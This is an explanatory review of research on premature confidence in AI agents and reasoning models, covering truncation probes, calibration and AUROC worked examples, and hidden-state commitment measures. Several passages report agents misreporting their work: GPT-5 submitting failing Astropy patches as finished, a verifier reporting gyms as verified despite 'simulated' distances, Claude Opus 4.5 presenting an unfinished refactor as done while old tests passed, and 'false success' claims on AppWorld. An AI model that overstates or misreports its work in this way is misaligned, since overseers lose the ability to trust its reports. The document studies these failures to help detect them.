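# Premature confidence on hard questions as a sign of unreliable AI agent work

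## What premature confidence is and what would make it a useful warning

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, file editing or code execution. Premature confidence means settling on an answer or a course of action before having the reasoning or evidence to support it. This matters because an agent that settles too soon can deliver work that looks finished but is wrong, and people who delegate work to agents often cannot check every result.

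One such run involved Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that uses each project's own tests to check repairs. In the Astropy task, the library silently converts a certain kind of array into a special wrapper class when a user adds it to a table. The correct repair changes four lines to remove the conversion. GPT-5 interpreted the task as adding a warning without changing the behaviour. After seven steps, it submitted the patch as finished work, and the patch failed the tests. All five of its attempts at the task ended this way.

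The misreading was defensible. In Lightrun's copy of the issue, *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, the developer who filed it proposed warning users first and removing the conversion in a later release. Asking whether to add the warning or remove the conversion now would have settled the matter, but the agent worked through a bare command line and had nobody to ask. An operator watching for crashes or missing patches would have seen five clean completions. The case was not isolated, since GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs and solved the task in 44% of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the same mistake on the Astropy task even though it worked more slowly, taking 30 to 50 steps per run.

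### Commitment, and when it is premature

A run's trajectory is its full record of reasoning, actions and tool results, in order. The commitment point is the point in the trajectory after which the answer or course of action no longer changes. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) count a thought, an action and the resulting observation as one step, and they use "premature commitment" only for early settling that prevents useful revision. Early settling is often fine; a model that knows the capital of France is right to commit at once. Mehta and Datta therefore distinguish whether the process has stabilised from whether the result is correct. Their measure, which compares a model's internal states across repeated runs, covers only stabilisation.

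The term "premature confidence" comes from research on single answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use it to describe a model that commits to an answer early and spends the rest of its reasoning rationalising it. On one commonsense question, they cut the model's reasoning short at several points and asked for an answer each time. At every point, at least 92% of the replies matched the model's eventual answer, which suggests that the written reasoning was probably not producing the answer to that question.

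Agents can also correct themselves during a run, because their tools keep returning evidence, but they often fail to use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced how errors entered long runs, and found that in 68 of them (72%) something in the trajectory contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. These runs all contained a fault, so the count doesn't show how often agents also disregard contrary evidence in successful runs.

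Medicine has had a name for this error for much longer. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of studies of emergency clinicians, defines "premature closure" as a tendency to accept a diagnosis without sufficient information. Researchers have mostly inferred it after the fact. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it directly by timing 58 medical students as they diagnosed 12 written cases. Some cases included a striking but misleading detail. When that detail came first, mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 and reading time fell from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word, as if the students had stopped weighing what came next. When it came last, accuracy fell to 0.17, but reading time did not change significantly. Faster reading was therefore a sign of the error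 only when the misleading detail came first. The students were told to work fast and trust first impressions, which may have enlarged the effect.

### Three candidate signals

The most direct candidate measure is time to commitment, which is how far into a run or a chain of reasoning the agent stops changing course. Run length is a crude stand-in. Across 200 pairings of model and task, Mehta found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.26) between average run length and the pattern seen on Astropy, where the agent submits every time and never passes. The correlation also pools models whose runs averaged from 10.5 to 78.5 steps, so part of it may reflect which model did the work rather than how any particular run went.

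Another possible sign is whether the agent asks for clarification, or declines, when it lacks something it needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured necessary information in 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person. They call it "confident failure" when an agent never asks, forms a wrong belief and delivers plausible output. In one database task, GPT-5.4 had documentation stating that a column named economic_resilience did not exist, but it matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column anyway and ran the query. Not asking is informative only when the agent could have asked, so the Astropy run is not evidence on this point. Declining has to be tested separately, for example with medical questions from which the right option has been removed.

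The last candidate is a model's stated confidence, meaning the probability of success it gives when asked, compared with how hard the task really is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software repair that failed even though agents had estimated a 72% chance of success before the work began, 78% midway and 92% once the patch was complete. An estimate of 90% is reasonable on a task the model nearly always completes, but a warning sign on one it completes once in five tries. However, an operator rarely knows in advance which kind of task it is.

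### Calibration and discrimination, worked on ten runs

The usefulness of a stated probability depends on its calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the work succeeds, so that claims made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time. A signal discriminates well when it ranks successes above failures, even if its values are all too high or too low. A signal can have either property without the other.

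In an invented example, four of ten runs succeed, so the base rate, the share of all runs that succeed, is 40%. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with two artificial forecasts. The flat forecast gives every run a 40% chance of success, while the inflated forecast gives a 95% chance to each run that succeeds and 90% to each run that fails.

| Run | Outcome (1 = success) | Stated confidence | Flat forecast | Inflated forecast |
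|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **ECE** | | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
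| **Brier score** | | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. With stated confidence as the score, each of the three successes at 0.90 scores above four failures and ties with two, for 5 points. The success at 0.70 scores above two failures, ties with two and scores below two, for 3 points. The total is 18 out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.75.

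Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across confidence bands, with each band weighted by its share of the runs. Treating each distinct value as a band, the agent claimed 90% on five runs and succeeded on 60% of them, claimed 70% on three and succeeded on a third, and claimed 50% on two and succeeded on neither:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.90 − 0.60| + (3/10) × |0.70 − 0.33| + (2/10) × |0.50 − 0| = 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.10 = 0.36

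The result depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the bands. Putting every value from 0.90 to 1.00 into one band would lower the inflated forecast's ECE from 0.56 to 0.52.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over runs. Lower is better. For stated confidence:

Brier = (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.32

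The flat forecast has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so it offers no basis for preferring one run to another. It still beats the agent's stated confidence on the Brier score, which combines the two properties, so an operator who chose signals by that score alone would pick the flat forecast. The inflated forecast's probabilities are far too high, but accepting only runs above 92% would keep all four good ones and none of the bad. Stated confidence falls between the two in discrimination. Accepting only the runs at 90% would raise the share of correct work from 40% to 60%.

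Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past outcomes, an operator can learn that "90%" from this agent means something much lower, and adjust. No such adjustment helps the flat forecast. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches for 100 difficult software tasks and predicted an average success rate of 73%, when the true rate was 35%. Its ECE was 0.42 and its AUROC 0.58. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, cut the ECE to 0.01. But this rescaling doesn't change the order of the runs, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, close enough to 0.5 that the difference could be due to chance. AUROC is therefore the first number to look at when deciding which outputs to trust.

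### Why hard tasks are the ones that matter

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that in his experience agents oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult and hard to check with a program. Human reviewers are least able to catch the problem on those tasks, which is why a warning would be useful.

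He describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to convert some code to an asynchronous design that would allow interruptions at various points. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they tested code that had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had implemented the refactor, it answered that it had not. He "virtually never" sees a model volunteer doubt about the quality of its own work, although models often admit problems at once when asked directly. Doubt that an agent volunteers may therefore be quite a different signal from doubt it states on request.

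This is one practitioner's observation, and he gives no counts. It is based mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Greenblatt notes that his usage is unusual because it involves long autonomous runs on work that is hard to check. Others told him that the problem was milder in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He estimated about a 70% chance that these particular behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year. He acknowledges that Anthropic's published assessments of the two models were more favourable, and attributes the gap partly to his kind of usage and partly to the company's reliance on its own metrics.

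*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents that failed were less likely to claim success on harder tasks. It studied "false success", in which an agent claims completion but the state of the system shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated email, payment and shopping apps, among failed runs in which the agent had recorded whether it succeeded, it claimed success in 88% at the easiest level, 76% at the middle level and 70% at the hardest. The models, among them GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were old even then, and a program can check every AppWorld task, so the result does not cover the hard-to-check work that worries Greenblatt. The percentages are also shares of failures, not of all runs. If agents failed 20% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, they would falsely claim success in about 18% of easy runs and 42% of hard ones at these rates. Greenblatt's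 observation and the AppWorld result could both be true, though the AppWorld figures do count against any simple rule that agents grow less candid about failure as tasks get harder.

The test for each signal below is whether it distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, adds information beyond the task's difficulty, and comes early enough to act on. How early depends on the use. A warning midway through can prompt someone to stop a run that is going to fail, and a warning at the end can still prompt a review of the result, provided someone responds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports 14 runs in which an agent expressed uncertainty and nobody acted on it.

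The difficulty condition is the easiest one for a signal to fail unnoticed, because a signal that only identifies hard tasks can score well on a mixed batch and still be useless for choosing between two attempts at the same task. Difficulty can even reverse what a signal indicates. Advani found that on the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made fewer calls to the apps than agents that admitted failure, with averages of 23 and 37. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls, with averages of 51 and 34.

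## Measuring when a reasoning model settles on its answer

Early settling is easiest to measure on single questions, where a model writes out its reasoning and then gives one answer. The usual method is truncation, which means cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer early. Gai and colleagues did this with the commonsense question described earlier.

### Truncation, step by step

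Their full procedure runs as follows:

1. Let the model reason to the end and record its final answer.
2. Mark eleven evenly spaced points in the reasoning, from 0% (nothing written yet) to 100%.
3. At each point, discard everything that follows and prompt the model to answer immediately. Repeat this several times, because the replies vary.
4. Record the share of replies that match the final answer.
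5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, between those eleven shares and their positions. It is 1 when the share rises at every point and near 0 when there is no trend.
6. Label the run premature if ρ is below 0.4, and gradual otherwise.

"Confidence" here means how consistently the model gives the same forced answer. It differs from the probability a model states when asked, and it does not depend on whether the answer is right.

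The table shows three invented runs with ten forced answers at each point.

| Reasoning kept | Flat run | Rising run | Late run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
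| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Rank correlation ρ** | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| **Weighted score** | 0.04 | −0.64 | −0.31 |

In the rising run, only two neighbouring pairs are out of order. Four of the eleven ranks are therefore off by one, and the squared differences sum to 4:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (11 × (11² − 1)) = 1 − 24/1320 = 0.98

The flat run has many tied values, and each group of ties shares its average rank. The ordinary correlation between those ranks and the positions is 0.12. The procedure labels this run premature, as intended.

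It also mislabels the late run as premature. The model in that run had no stable answer until the very end, but ρ measures only whether the shares trend upward, so it cannot distinguish shares that stay low from shares that stay high. Gai and colleagues' second measure handles this case better. It multiplies the shares at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 and adds the results, so a higher score means earlier settling. The late run's score then falls between those of the other two. With the second measure's cut-off tuned to each benchmark, the two measures gave the same label to more than 87% of samples, so this kind of mislabelling probably affects a minority of runs.

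Either way, the measure requires the final answer for comparison, so it can prompt a review of finished work but can't stop a run midway. It also takes a lot of compute, since ten replies at eleven points add 110 short generations to each run. The operator needs the full written reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy of it.

### What early settling predicted

Gai and colleagues applied the procedure to two models with 32 billion parameters, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. To measure the outcome, they had OpenAI's o3-mini break each piece of reasoning into single statements and check each one against the question and the earlier statements, rather than counting wrong answers.

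The most common flaw was a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning before it. For example, one commonsense question was about what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model reasoned that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it, then chose "go to jail".

| Benchmark | Flaws per sample, premature | Flaws per sample, gradual | Samples with any flaw, premature / gradual |
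|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (commonsense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% / 16.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% / 81.9% |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% in both |
| MuSR (long puzzles, such as murder mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% / 63.3% |

The difference is large on CSQA, moderate on LSAT and slight on the other two. On MuSR it reverses at some cut-offs. The size of the difference also depends on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced o3-mini, the CSQA difference narrowed to 30.0% against 20.4%.

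Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct answers only, because wrong answers tend to come with bad reasoning and that alone could have produced the pattern. The judge still found flawed reasoning more often in premature samples than in gradual ones, at 10.0% versus 4.8% on CSQA and 71.4% versus 56.8% on GPQA.

Someone deciding whether to accept an output mostly wants to know whether it is wrong, and flawed reasoning is a poor indicator of that. On MuSR, the judge found at least one flaw in 67.2% of correct answers and none in 18.7% of wrong ones. The CSQA percentages still allow a rough estimate of error rates. If the judge flagged every wrong answer, and w is the share of wrong answers among premature samples, then w + (1 − w) × 0.10 = 0.40, so w = 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.12 for gradual samples. Both shares would be higher if the judge missed some wrong answers.

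Early settling on CSQA was therefore probably associated with an error rate two or three times as high. This estimate is rough because the percentages could come from a premature group of only 30 samples. It also compares different questions, so it can't show whether early settling helps predict errors once we know which questions are hard.

### Easy questions and large models

A model that can answer correctly without reasoning also produces a flat, high curve, and this is common. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made three Qwen3 models give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the model never changed the answer it gave before any reasoning. Across all tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer on only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens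 (words or word fragments) after settling.

Datta and colleagues define settling as the last change in the forced answer, the commitment point defined earlier. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, the forced answer briefly changed and then changed back about three times per run. One such flip near the end would make a run that settled early look like it settled late, so they also used a second measure that counts a change only once the new answer has held for several sentences in a row. When the task was to choose one tool from a fixed set, the choice almost never changed, which suggests that a model may make some of an agent's decisions before it writes any reasoning.

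When so many runs settle immediately, early settling is a useful warning only if those runs are often wrong. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that such runs are usually right. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Besides truncation, they used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations.

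On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, both methods could predict the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 runs by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Stopping the model as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so most of the early settling on these questions did no harm.

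On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, both methods started near chance and improved gradually. Arithmetic looks more like GPQA-Diamond. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted two small Qwen2.5 models as they worked through school mathematics problems. After the first step, each model could answer fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually got right.

Gai and colleagues report the opposite, that premature confidence grows as tasks get harder. Their evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In these experiments they compared each forced answer with the correct answer instead of with the model's own final answer, so a run that never finds the solution scores zero at every point. Its flat curve gets a weighted score of 0, which counts as more premature than the −0.64 of a run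 whose curve rises.

The higher failure rate alone could therefore produce most of the trend. The average score was −0.276 on an easier version, where the model solved 79.2% of puzzles, and −0.018 on a harder one, where it solved 19.1%. If every solved run had scored −0.35 and every failed run 0, the averages would have been −0.28 and −0.07, without any change in when the model settled.

Studies that tracked the answer in other ways found that models settled later on harder questions. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, found that the correct answer could be reliably reached 13% of the way through the reasoning on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, compared with 63% on the hardest. The Countdown result is therefore a weak basis for expecting more premature confidence on hard tasks.

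The trend with model size has better support. Gai and colleagues compared three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on chemistry questions, before any reinforcement learning. The share of premature runs rose with each increase in size, even among runs that ended in correct answers. Boppana and colleagues saw a similar pattern between the smallest and largest models in the DeepSeek-R1 family, although the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had much the same results.

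*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried the approach on the 7-billion-parameter member of that family and found no early settling. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its probe predicted the final answer correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. This result fits the trend but is weak evidence, because one of the experiment's controls failed and the probe was given only a short stretch of text. The trend may have a harmless explanation, since larger models know more answers. Either way, a cut-off tuned on one model may flag far too many runs when the operator moves to a larger one.

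### When forcing an answer hides it

Truncation works only if a model that has settled on an answer can state it when interrupted. Wang and Zhu tested this by applying two probes to the same partial reasoning. The first forces an immediate answer, as Gai and colleagues do. The second lets the model continue freely eight times and counts how many continuations reach the correct answer.

When Qwen3-32B in thinking mode continued from the first 10% of its reasoning, it reached the right answer in at least six of eight continuations on 70% of 500 mathematics problems. It was right on only 34% when forced to answer at that point. The paper calls this difference the detection–extraction gap. Its abstract says forced answers fail on 42% of the recoverable problems, meaning those with at least six correct continuations, but the 208 failures it counts are 42% of all 500 problems and about 59% of the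 roughly 350 recoverable ones.

The wrong forced answers were often partial results. Asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the model gave 50 instead of −50. On a problem that applies a function four times and then takes a square root, it gave 4, an intermediate value, instead of 256. All eight free continuations solved both problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in arithmetic. Many models could answer before writing anything, did badly when interrupted partway, and recovered near the end. Interrupting a model may make it give a partial result it has already written, even when it still has what it needs for the final answer.

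Truncation can therefore miss early settling. Suppose the shares of matching answers at the eleven points are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The model gave its final answer nine times out of ten before any reasoning, but ρ is 0.43, so the run counts as gradual.

Across five model set-ups and benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, Wang and Zhu report that 52–88% of reasoning tokens come after the answer is already recoverable. An answer can be recoverable before the model has settled on it, so this doesn't show that models usually commit early when they get things right. In the free continuations used to test recoverability, the model could reason for as long as it needed, and on the mathematics problems the continuations ran about 1.05 times as long as the reasoning left in the original. Starting from scratch eight times also worked almost as well as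 continuing from the 10% mark, with a difference of 1.4 percentage points. On those problems, a high recoverability score mostly shows that the model solves them reliably.

The early reasoning mattered more on GPQA-Diamond, where starting from scratch lowered accuracy by 14–20 points. The figures cover only problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts, and they track only the correct answer. They show that success often becomes likely early, but not how often failed runs settle just as early. The stopping experiment by Boppana and colleagues is more direct evidence that early commitment is often harmless.

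A model can also go wrong by changing its answer late. In one comparison, Wang and Zhu found 29 problems on which Qwen3-8B in thinking mode first reached the correct answer, then kept reasoning and switched to a wrong one. A check for early settling would not flag those runs.

### Failures that settle early and failures that stay in doubt

In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found that right runs reached high confidence sooner than wrong ones. We would expect the opposite if early settling were a good sign of error. The researchers made Qwen3-4B give intermediate answers to problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, and measured its confidence in each answer as the average probability it gave to the answer's tokens.

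Correct runs became confident early and averaged 12,000 tokens, while incorrect runs wavered and averaged more than 25,000. These averages pool 60 problems, so part of the difference may arise because harder problems lead to longer runs and more wrong answers. Still, a reviewer who flagged the quick, confident runs would mostly have flagged correct ones.

Hosseini and colleagues built a stopping rule on this pattern. It marks a step as unstable when 2c − p < 0.55, where c is the current confidence and p the previous one. Since 2c − p is what confidence would become if the latest change repeated, the rule catches both low confidence and sudden drops. It adds up the unstable steps, giving more weight to early ones, and ends the run when the total passes a limit or confidence becomes high enough. Over several benchmarks and models, it cut token use by 25–50% compared with reasoning to the end,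 at similar accuracy. Unlike the measure of Gai and colleagues, it works during the run.

They also found that early confidence distinguished correct runs from incorrect ones better than late confidence did, because even incorrect runs eventually became confident. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite on three other benchmarks, where confidence distinguished them best near the end of the reasoning. The two studies used different tasks and measures of confidence, and no single point in the reasoning seems to be the best place to measure it.

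Some errors follow early settling. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and kept it. Even a perfect detector of early settling would have missed the other two-thirds, which took shape later. It's also impossible to tell from the 33.8% figure whether early settling predicts error, because correct answers may settle early just as often.

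Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Language Models Fail* that models fail in two ways. In committed failure, the model commits to a wrong path early and follows it to the end. In persistent uncertainty, it never settles, and uncertainty builds up over the whole run.

They look for the difference in the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which show how open the choice was at each step. They use these probabilities to compute ten measures of uncertainty over the first 128 tokens, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and over the full reasoning. They then use a simple statistical classifier to predict failure from the measures for each stretch. If some early stretch predicts failure better than the full reasoning does, they label that combination of model and benchmark committed. If the full reasoning is always best, they label it persistent. Of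 23 combinations, 14 were committed and nine were persistent.

They use "commitment point" for the stretch where uncertainty best predicts failure. This differs from the commitment point measured by truncation, and nobody checked whether the answer stopped changing there. The labels describe combinations of model and benchmark, so they don't show how any single run failed. Llama-3.1-8B counts as committed on school mathematics and persistent on harder mathematics, while GPT-OSS-20B shows the opposite pattern.

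The evidence for two separate kinds is modest. Thoria and colleagues score their predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real failures, averaged over different levels of sensitivity. A perfect score is 1.0. Across the combinations, the best early stretch beat the full reasoning by 0.013 on average. The 14 committed combinations were labelled that way because an early stretch did better, so the fact that all 14 show this advantage is little evidence of a separate kind. The researchers also picked the best of up to six stretches for each combination, which favours the early ones.

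The distinction still matters for choosing a response. A model that has committed to a wrong path may repeat the same error on every attempt, as GPT-5 did in all five of its runs on the Astropy task, and the agreement between attempts would look like success. When a model remains in doubt, its attempts tend to disagree, and that disagreement is a warning. An operator who checks only for early, confident settling would miss these failures, although they may be easier to catch because the doubt is visible.

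Boppana and colleagues found some evidence that visible doubt reflects real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations appeared in 4.5% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning steps in ordinary runs, and in 2.0% in runs where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The comparison did not take into account whether the model's answers were right.

Thoria and colleagues tested repeated sampling on GPQA-Diamond with one committed and two persistent combinations, drawing 15 answers per question. Agreement between answers predicted failure with a score of about 0.78, against about 0.42 for uncertainty within a single run. Agreement worked well for all three combinations, including the committed one, where their account predicts it should have trouble. Adding single-run uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, gains small enough to be due to chance. Comparing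 answers was much the better test here, but it requires running several attempts and can't detect an error that they all share.

### Whether longer reasoning creates false confidence

Early settling might also distort the confidence a model states afterwards. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) suggest a mechanism they call hypothesis lock-in, in which the first few words of the reasoning commit the model to a hypothesis and each later word depends on the words before it. The text therefore grows more consistent with the hypothesis as it gets longer, and that consistency makes the model more confident. Their mathematical argument assumes that the model rarely abandons its first hypothesis, though they acknowledge that real models sometimes do.

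They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B with 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. They used four prompts that called for different amounts of reasoning, then asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows mean confidence, calculated by adding the overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) to accuracy.

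| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% |

False confidence grew only between brief and step-by-step reasoning, almost entirely because accuracy fell. Stated confidence was above 95% under every prompt. The model was most overconfident when it did no reasoning, and the longest reasoning halved the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

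Hiremath and Hiremath base their main claim on expected calibration error, which they report as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four prompts. Those numbers can't be right, because by their own formula this error can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.245. Only 574 of the 1,368 replies were usable, and the model may have been less likely to give a usable reply when its confidence was low. At most, the experiment suggests that a small model can be more overconfident after some extra reasoning than after a little.

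*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) offers a cleaner test of whether a model's confidence grows even when its answer is wrong. It followed Qwen3-VL-8B through math problems with images and measured, at each point in the reasoning, the probability the model gave to the answer it would eventually choose. That probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Some rise is expected because the measure tracks whichever answer the model ends on, but the similar rates mean that growing confidence did not help identify the correct answers.

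## Measuring when a multi-step agent settles on a course

Truncation is harder to use on an agent than on a reasoning model. A reasoning model works from a fixed question, so a researcher can cut off its text anywhere and ask for an answer. An agent reads files, runs tests and edits code, and its actions change what it sees later. To resume a run from the middle, the researcher must restore every file, database and web page to its state at that step, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

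Halfway through a software repair, an agent may also have no answer to extract because it has not yet written a patch, and forcing it to write one mostly tests how well it guesses from partial evidence. Agents also settle different things at different times. In the Astropy task, GPT-5 could have rewritten its code many times without dropping its belief that the task called for a warning. An agent may change its search direction midway, so an early plan is not necessarily a commitment.

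Researchers have tried two substitutes for truncation. One is to compare several runs of the same task to see whether they have converged. The other is to search the log of a single run for the first action that suggests a decision.

### Comparing internal states across runs

Mehta and Datta took the first approach. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent used ReAct, a format that alternates thoughts with actions such as searches, and averaged about 12 steps per run.

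At every token, each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Mehta and Datta recorded the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of step 4. If ten runs on one question have nearly the same state at that step, chance probably has little further influence on the agent's course.

They call the measure "representational commitment". It takes every pair of runs on a question, computes the cosine similarity of their two hidden states, and averages the results. For n runs, with hᵢ as the state of run i at a given step:

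C = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖), summed over all pairs i < j

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Ten runs make 45 pairs. With only three runs and pairwise similarities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92, C would be 0.95.

Mehta and Datta compared this with how much the agent's behaviour varied across whole runs. Their main measure was the coefficient of variation of the step count, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Four runs of 10, 12, 12 and 14 steps have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so the coefficient is 0.12.

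Questions with more similar states at step 4 had less variable runs (r = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.51 to −0.16). Similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions (r² ≈ 0.12). Mehta and Datta found the same pattern in the sequences of actions, and in two other models and a second benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Step | Correlation with variability |
|---|---|---|---|
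| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.36 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 5 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | −0.83 |

StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require unstated intermediate steps. The correlation is much stronger on these questions, but the runs averaged only 5.1 steps, so little of a run could still vary after step 3. Some of these figures come from the step or layer where the correlation was strongest. The best step and layer differ between models and tasks, so a new task would need its own calibration.

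The measure can work as a monitor during a run. With three partial runs per question, a classifier distinguished consistent questions from variable ones with an AUROC of 0.81, and with ten runs it reached 0.97. Those figures use groups based on fifths of the questions. When the classifier instead separated the more variable half from the less variable half, the ten-run score fell to 0.73. These scores measure how well the monitor predicts consistency, not success.

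### Why a settled agent may still be wrong

The link disappears on hard questions, where an operator has more need of a warning. HotpotQA labels its questions by difficulty, and the correlation was between −0.50 and −0.57 in most of the network on the easy ones, but −0.02 on the hard ones. Mehta and Datta had also adjusted for accuracy and difficulty across the whole set, and the correlation had strengthened to −0.45. That adjustment removes the average difference between easy and hard questions, but it can't show whether the link holds within each group.

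Overlap in what the runs read also explains much of the result. If ten runs make the same search and get the same article, their hidden states will be similar partly because the model has just read the same words. Mehta and Datta measured the overlap in retrieved text over the first three steps with TF-IDF, a standard method that gives rare words more weight. Text overlap predicted variability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and controlling for overlap in the full text removed the association between hidden states and variability. An operator of this agent would probably have done better to compare the retrieved documents, which requires no access to the model's internals.

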